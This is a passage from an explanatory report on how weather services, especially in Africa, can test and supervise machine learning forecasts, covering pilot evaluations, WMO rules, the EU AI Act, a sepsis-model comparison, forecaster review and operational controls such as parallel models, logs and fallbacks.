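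The main weakness is that the researchers trained the network on IMERG and also scored it against IMERG, so the published scores include no independent check from forecasters or residents. ICPAC's *SEWAA Forecasts of East African Rainfall* maps how reliable the forecast probabilities were in 2021, 2023 and 2024. If these maps use the version that Cooper and colleagues describe, its training data included 2021, so that year may make the forecasts look more reliable than they are.

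Uganda has digitised paper records of weather observations dating back to the 1940s, which a weather service could use to correct forecasts for local conditions. Machio also proposes using local knowledge of animals, plants and winds as a source of ground truth, but no trial has yet tested this.

ANDeL, a project at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana, makes nowcasts, which are forecasts for the next few hours. Its neural network takes a sequence of IMERG rainfall maps and predicts the maps that follow. Aryee and Afful (2025) report in *Forecasting the Future, Now* that the network reproduced the location, intensity and movement of rain across West Africa well, with some distortion in individual storms. The hit rate and the critical success index generally fell as lead time increased to 150 minutes.

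A falling score is normal for any nowcast and doesn't show whether the network is useful. Comparing the network with a simple program that moves the latest rain map along with the wind would be more informative. Scores on past data may also overstate live performance, because a nowcast needs rainfall estimates that are only minutes old, while the most accurate version of IMERG appears months later. ANDeL's developers plan to bring in reports from residents, but so far satellites have supplied the ground truth.

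### Residents as observers

Residents already report on nowcasts in Mozambique, South Africa and Zambia. The WISER-EWSA project first tried this in a short testbed, a live exercise in which forecasters and researchers try out new methods together. Participants said afterwards that two weeks was too short if the weather was dry. The second testbed therefore lasted a whole rainy season and involved 42 forecasters and 122 community observers, according to San Roman Pineda, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *WISER EWSA King-Size Testbed Report*.

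Forecasters issued nowcasts when they expected rain above a set amount, which was 10 millimetres in three hours for most of the season. During a nine-day intensive phase, they worked around the clock and sent a nowcast every two hours for Kanyama, a flood-prone part of Lusaka. Observers received the nowcasts on WhatsApp and replied with messages, photographs, videos and online forms.

These reports contain information that instruments can't provide. A rain gauge in Kanyama would measure rainfall but not which streets had flooded, because that also depends on the drains. The reports were also the most independent check on the nowcasts. Forecasters compared the nowcasts with several satellite products too, but they had used some of the same products to make them.

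Until January, the project asked the Kanyama observers for feedback only on days with rain, so their reports from that period can understate false alarms. Suppose forecasters issue 20 nowcasts of heavy rain, and 12 are right, 3 are followed by light rain and 5 by dry weather. The true false alarm ratio is 40%, but observers who report only on wet days would record 3 false alarms in 15 nowcasts, or 20%. The observers later agreed to report every day, which removes this bias as long as they continue to do so.

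Choosing which nowcasts to check introduced another bias. During the intensive phase in Lusaka, forecasters picked one significant nowcast per country from the previous shift, giving priority to high-impact weather, and judged it a hit, miss, false alarm or correct rejection. This is a good way to learn which satellite product works best for each kind of storm, but hand-picked cases can't be used to calculate a hit rate.

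The testbed also cannot show how well any one machine learning model performs, because forecasters combined many products and the mix changed during the season. In January 2025, a cyberattack on the South African Weather Service took down a website that all three services relied on. Forecasters turned to other tools, including Rain over Africa, which uses machine learning to estimate rainfall from satellite images. The testbed is better evidence about the whole process of making and sending nowcasts. Nowcasting was new to forecasters in Mozambique and Zambia, and their services kept it going for a full season.

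Observers also passed the warnings on. The project estimated that they reached 1,047 residents in Kanyama and more than 1,563 in Boane, Mozambique. All 15 observers surveyed in Zambia said that taking part had improved their knowledge of weather information. The project did not measure whether fewer people were hurt or lost property.

### Warnings that did not lead to evacuation

In November 2026 the University of Bristol published results from a study that included household surveys on cyclone warnings in Madagascar, Malawi and Mozambique. Warnings had reached 90% of people in Madagascar, 80% in Malawi and 77% in Mozambique, but fewer than half evacuated after an alert. Some of those who stayed had too little notice or doubted the warning, and others could not move or could not afford to.

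These figures show how much protection can be lost after a correct forecast, though some households may have been right to stay, because staying may be safer for people in sturdy houses on high ground. Suppose a service forecasts 70% of dangerous cyclones, its warnings reach 80% of the households at risk, and half of those households leave. On average, 28% of households at risk would get out in time. Forecasting 80% of dangerous cyclones would increase that to 32%. Increasing the share of warned households that leave to 70%, for example by providing transport and shelters, would increase it to 39%.

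Forecast quality still affects the later steps. A forecast that is accurate a day earlier gives people more time, and fewer false alarms may make them less sceptical. But a better model doesn't provide money for transport. The researchers' six recommendations include testing warning systems under stress, involving communities in their design and improving coordination between agencies. They also call for a better understanding of unprecedented events, which are especially unlikely to occur during a short trial.

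### Rare disasters and short pilots

A flood that occurs once in ten years on average has a 10% chance of happening during a one-season pilot and a 41% chance over five seasons. If one such flood happens and the model predicts it, the Wilson interval for the model's detection rate runs from about 20% to 100%, so a model that misses most such floods could easily have predicted this one. A season without such a flood does not test whether the model can predict one.

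Short pilots can reveal other problems. The trials in Malawi and southern Africa found power cuts, unreliable websites, forecasts that put rain in the wrong places, and warnings that residents found hard to understand. A service can learn about these problems within months. Any of them could ruin a warning, and all except the misplaced rain could do so even if the model were perfect.

Extending a pilot is difficult. *Co-designed impact-based forecast tools and trainings to advise on early warning* (Eichler, 2026), an ECMWF study of warning systems in Africa, found that many projects are short-lived and hard to maintain once outside funding ends. It listed 88 relevant projects in Eastern Africa alone. When a project closes, its record of forecasts may end too. Models also change during a pilot. Bris went from single forecasts to an ensemble, so results for the older version may not apply to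 the one now in Malawi.

Rerunning the current model on past storms, as the developers did with Jude, adds useful cases only if the model was not trained on those storms. The training data for an earlier version of Bris ran until 31 May 2023, according to *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model to capture physical balances* (2026). They therefore include Cyclone Freddy, which struck Malawi in early 2023 and killed more than 1,500 people across the region. A good forecast of Freddy from that version would be weak evidence of how well it would forecast a similar cyclone in the future.

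## Rules for approving and supervising machine learning forecasts

WMO has not announced a rule requiring weather services to test machine learning models at their own stations before using them for public warnings. Its regulations require countries to run warning services and name the bodies responsible for them, but each country chooses its own forecast models. WMO began work on guidance for machine learning forecasts in 2025 and was still writing the technical part in mid-2026.

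### What WMO requires and what it recommends

WMO's technical regulations contain standard practices, which countries "shall" follow, and recommended practices, which they "should" follow. Under an older edition of the rules, countries had to give notice of any standard practice they did not intend to apply, but seldom had to report ignoring a recommended one. The standards allow exceptions, because WMO's founding convention lets a country that finds a requirement impracticable explain why.

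In October 2025 the World Meteorological Congress, WMO's highest body, added a section on early warning services to these regulations. WMO (2026) explained to its members in August that countries must now establish and operate warning services, designate official providers with clearly defined responsibilities, and make sure that warnings reach people. The section recommends but does not require the Common Alerting Protocol, a standard digital format that phones, broadcasters and websites can read. The requirements apply whether the forecast behind a warning came from a machine learning model, a physics-based model or a forecaster looking at satellite images.

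The same Congress passed a separate resolution on machine learning, which comes closest to a testing requirement. According to WMO's *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings* (2025), the resolution recognises that AI systems still have trouble with local high-impact weather and river forecasting, and that these problems must be "addressed, tested, and demonstrated for operational use". The announcement does not specify who should do the testing, at how many stations, or what score would be good enough.

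| Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Running a warning service and naming official providers | Required of countries |
| Issuing alerts in the standard digital format | Recommended |
| Forecasts from companies and universities | Policy guidance since June 2025 |
| Technical guidance on machine learning forecasts | Still in development in July 2026 |
| Testing a model locally before it informs a warning | No requirement announced |

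WMO requires designated global centres to produce standard verification scores, as set out in its manual for the WMO Integrated Processing and Prediction System (WIPPS), the network of centres that supply forecasts to other countries. But these scores cover areas such as the whole of the tropics, so a centre can comply without knowing how its model performs in a single country such as Malawi.

### Companies and pilot projects

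Government centres have traditionally supplied WIPPS's forecasts. In June 2025, WMO's Executive Council adopted policy guidance on contributions from "non-traditional sources", including those that use AI (*EC-79 Resolutions and Recommendations*). *Empowering WMO Members to leverage AI* (Bouchet, Stav and Honda, 2025) defines these sources as private companies and anyone else that is not a national governmental organisation.

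In a presentation that month, WMO (2025) said companies must commit to sustainability and transparency before their tools are brought into operations. Sustainability matters because a service that builds its cyclone warnings around a free model needs to know the company will still be running it next season. Transparency is harder to agree on. At talks with Google, Microsoft and other developers, WMO (2025) noted that companies have to balance the detail they publish against protecting their investment. A weather service can score a closed model's forecasts without knowing how the model works. But unless the developer discloses which years the model was trained on, the service can't tell whether a past cyclone is a fair test.

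In *Forecasting the Future* (Jean, Pappenberger and colleagues, 2025), senior officials from WMO and forecasting centres call verification a crucial step before operational use. They expect the WIPPS pilot projects, which include the Malawi trial, to help determine how many observations a local machine learning system needs and when a model that works in one region can be transferred to another. Both questions were still open when WMO adopted its decisions, which may be one reason it set no testing standard.

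The pilot on river floods involves 14 countries, including India, Pakistan, Mauritius and South Africa, and several modelling centres, including Google and ECMWF. Participants are to suggest how to verify global flood forecasts and what requirements the forecasts should meet to join WIPPS. If WMO adopts these suggestions, they could become the first entry test for a company's forecasts.

The Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project, a research project, is building a public database of forecasts from physics-based, machine learning and hybrid systems. Each model runs both from its own starting state and from one that all the models share. If a model beats the others only when it uses its own starting state, its advantage probably comes from that starting state, in which case a country that plans to run the model from a different one would not get the same benefit.

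The Executive Council also created a Joint Advisory Group on Artificial Intelligence. The group provides "advice, oversight, coordination and monitoring" of WMO's own activities and focuses on promoting and speeding up the use of AI, according to WMO's *Joint Advisory Group on Artificial Intelligence*. It doesn't license models, but Jean and colleagues expected it to examine whether the existing rules for physics-based forecasts are sufficient for machine learning. The group was slow to start because the countries concerned had until 30 January 2026 to object to the experts WMO had chosen (WMO's *Selection of experts to serve in the Joint Advisory Group* (2025)).

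### Decisions in 2026

The Executive Council met again in June 2026, when members owed WMO 77.8 million Swiss francs in contributions. Celeste Saulo, WMO's Secretary-General, told the opening session that putting off training in AI would "widen gaps that take a decade to close" (WMO, 2026). The Council divided WMO's planned work into core functions, activities to scale back and activities to defer. Saulo's summary for foreign ministers, *Outcomes of the eightieth session of the WMO Executive Council (EC-80)* (Saulo, 2026), lists no rule on machine learning forecasts among the main results.

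In July the committee that oversees WIPPS discussed the technical guidance on AI. According to the agenda (WMO, 2026), one of the committee's teams was reviewing the standard scores for forecasts, and another was developing standard scores for tropical cyclones. The cyclone scores matter most for data-sparse regions, where agencies measure cyclone winds differently and have few storms to count.

WMO's infrastructure commission met from 23 to 27 November with a new WIPPS strategy and changes to the WIPPS manual on its agenda. The main decisions WMO (2026) announced at the end were about data exchange. The commission approved technical regulations for WMO's data-sharing system and began the next phase of a standard for collecting readings from weather instruments. More reliable station data would make local testing easier, but these decisions don't require anyone to test forecasts locally.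 WMO's Congress next meets in June 2027.

### Who is answerable when a warning fails

According to WMO, warnings should come from the official provider that the country has designated, usually its weather service. WMO calls this the principle of a single authoritative voice, and it applies even when the service uses a company's model. Whether a family that lost its home after a missed warning can claim compensation depends on national law.

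Governments may be well protected from lawsuits over forecasts. In 1980 a storm killed lobster fishermen off New England after the wind sensor on a weather buoy had failed. A trial court held the US government liable for not repairing the buoy, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision in *Brown v. United States* (1986) because the law shields the government's discretionary choices about how to run a weather service. Courts in other countries might decide differently, and a case about a machine learning model would raise further questions, such as whether the weather service knew of the model's weaknesses.

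Responsibility is harder to trace if one system makes the forecast, classifies the expected weather as dangerous and writes the alert. After talks with developers, WMO acknowledged that such end-to-end systems may conflict with the principle that warnings should come from a single authoritative voice. A weather service can make responsibility clearer by naming the person who approves each type of warning and by contractually requiring the developer to give notice before changing the model.

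### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists eight areas in which an AI system can be high-risk. They include policing, education, employment and essential public services, but not weather forecasts or public weather warnings.

Two entries come close to covering weather forecasts. One covers systems that rank emergency calls or dispatch ambulances, firefighters or police. A flood forecast may lead to a rescue, but it doesn't rank calls or dispatch crews. The other covers safety components in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A model that automatically controlled a drinking-water reservoir during heavy rain might qualify, but the same model probably would not if it only advised a forecaster. The Act also covers safety components of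 regulated products such as machinery and medical devices, but a public weather warning is not such a component.

The omission matters because the Act would otherwise require something close to local validation. Article 10 requires the training and test data for a high-risk system to take account of the geographical setting in which people will use it. Article 14 requires human oversight and warns of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. European legislators could add weather warnings to the list, but the Act would still have little direct effect on a weather service in Africa, South Asia or the Pacific.

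### What happened with a hospital warning system

Hundreds of US hospitals were using a warning model that did much worse when outsiders tested it. The model, from the software company Epic Systems, predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

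Wong and colleagues measured the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. They found 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold they examined, the model had a hit rate of 33% and a false alarm ratio of 88%, and it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) later found that much of the sepsis model's apparent skill was circular, because it came from signs that doctors already suspected an infection. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.87 when the study counted scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when it counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when it stopped at the first order for a blood culture. A weather model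 can look better than it is for a similar reason when it is tested against a reanalysis that resembles its training data.

Health bodies have since required more disclosure but have mostly recommended local testing rather than required it. A 2024 US rule made developers of certified health-record software tell hospitals how their predictive tools had performed on outside data and, where the information existed, on local data. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping those requirements. Earlier that year, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued voluntary guidance advising hospitals to validate AI tools locally and keep monitoring them. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices get planned changes to a model approved in advance if they specify how they will test each change.

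Weather services could copy the disclosure rule and the plan for testing changes more easily than a strict requirement for local validation. The Michigan hospital recorded more than 2,500 sepsis cases in less than a year, but a district with three floods a season would need decades to collect even the 80 events in the earlier example.

### Should forecasters have the last word?

Andrew Tupper, WMO's chief of early warning services, told Pacific weather services in September 2026 to embrace AI but keep their "brains switched on". He warned that AI can confidently give a wrong answer when given poor information, and that communities may get conflicting advice from apps, social media and official services (PINA's *‘Don’t switch your brain off’* (2026)). Ramsdale of the Met Office also argues for human expertise in *Beyond the forecast* (2026). Jean and colleagues expect that some routine forecasts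 may become fully automatic but human experts will probably continue to check warnings that protect lives.

The argument for forecaster review is strongest where forecasters have information that the model lacks. A forecaster in Lilongwe can telephone a district office, see on the latest satellite image that a storm is not where the model predicted, or remember that a certain valley floods after modest rain. A forecaster who looks only at the model's maps has no independent information to add.

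Forecasters reviewing a model's output may accept a bad forecast because the model is usually right, or they may change a good one. In the invented district from earlier, the model gave 14 correct warnings and 21 false alarms, and missed 6 floods. Suppose a forecaster catches 3 of the missed floods and cancels 12 of the false alarms, but also cancels 4 of the correct warnings. The false alarm ratio falls from 60% to 41%, and the total cost, using the earlier figures, falls from 950,000 to 920,000 dollars, but the service now misses 7 floods instead of 6.

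The best measurements of how forecasters' changes affect computer forecasts predate the current machine learning models. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (2014), Novak and colleagues analysed years of forecasts from a US national centre. For rain of at least 25 millimetres in the next day, the forecasters did 20 to 40% better than the two main American models and 5 to 15% better than ECMWF's. Changing a computed temperature by more than about 4 °C generally improved the forecast a great deal. But the forecasters did not outperform the best statistically corrected ensembles available at about the same time.

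In 2025 the US National Hurricane Center's forecasters mostly did worse than DeepMind's model at predicting storms' tracks but better at predicting their intensity, so they too seem to add most where models are weak. Both American centres have plenty of observations and find out quickly when they are wrong, so their forecasters may be better at judging a model than those in a service that gets little feedback.

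These scores don't measure how often forecasters defer to a wrong model, because forecasters whose final forecast matches the model's may have reached it independently. A service could measure deference by having forecasters record their own probability of flood rain before and after they see the machine learning forecast. If their second estimates were often worse than their first, they would be relying on the model too much. The service would probably have to use moderate rain for this test, because it would have few floods to score.

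### Controls when local measurements are scarce

A weather service can supervise a model even if it can't measure the model's accuracy well. Most services can apply six controls, although a small service would have to take its physics-based forecasts from another centre.

| Control | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based model run in parallel | Errors that only one model makes | Errors both models inherit from the same analysis |
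| Disagreement alerts | Days when one model predicts danger and the other doesn't | Events that both models miss, and which model is right |
| Logged forecasts | Poor calibration, gradual loss of skill and selective memory of successes | Events that nobody recorded |
| Version control | Which model produced a forecast, and unannounced changes | Faults that were there from the start |
| Re-testing after each change | Loss of accuracy on known cases | Kinds of weather absent from those cases |
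| Stated fallback | Nothing by itself, but it limits the harm from a known failure | Failures that nobody notices |

A disagreement alert routinely compares the parallel models and flags cases where their forecasts differ. Suppose the machine learning model misses 20 of 100 floods and the physics-based model misses 30. If their misses are unrelated, both models miss about 6 floods, and the alert flags the other 14 that the machine learning model missed. If most of the misses occur because both models start from the same poor analysis, both might miss 15, and the alert would flag only 5. The absence of an alert is therefore much less reassuring where observations are sparse.

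The service can also learn from how often the two models disagree, which it can measure without local observations. If they usually differ about flood rain on 3% of days and this rises to 10% after an upgrade, something has changed. The service won't know which model is at fault, but it can ask the developers and rely on other evidence until it finds out.

A useful log records the time of issue, the model's raw forecast, the corrected version, the forecaster's changes and the final decision, even on days with no warning. It can be small, since a forecast for 100 stations with four variables and 40 time steps contains 16,000 numbers, well under a megabyte. If a dam operator later shares its gauge readings or volunteers type up paper records, the service can use the log to score forecasts that it couldn't check when it issued them.

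Version control means giving each version of the model, its settings and its post-processing a fixed label. If the service holds the model's files, a program can compute a short code from them, and the code will change if anyone alters the files. If the model runs on a company's computers, the service depends on the company to announce changes. The log should also record which version of the analysis started each forecast, because a new version can make an unchanged model less accurate, as happened with GraphCast.

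To re-test a model after an update, a service can run the old and new versions on a fixed set of past days that includes both ordinary and dangerous weather. The dangerous days should come from years that neither version was trained on. An improvement in the model can make the final forecast worse. Suppose a model's forecasts used to be 2 °C too cool in a valley, and post-processing added 2 °C. If a new version removes the error but the service keeps the old correction, the valley's forecasts will be 2 °C too warm. The same problem can arise when an instrument is moved or replaced, because the new readings may differ from those the correction was based on.

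Where it has no stations, the service can still compare the two versions. If the new version predicts 30% less rain on the wettest days, it will trigger fewer warnings at the same threshold. That difference is a reason to keep the old version running until the service has checked more storms, though it doesn't show which version is right.

A fallback plan states when forecasters will stop using the model, what they will use instead and who decides. They could stop if a forecast hasn't arrived by a set hour or contains an impossible value, such as FourCastNet's winds of more than 500 knots. The replacement might be a regional centre's advice or the last forecast that arrived intact, together with satellite images. The replacement should not rely on the same power supply and internet connection as the model, and forecasters need to practise with it before the cyclone season.
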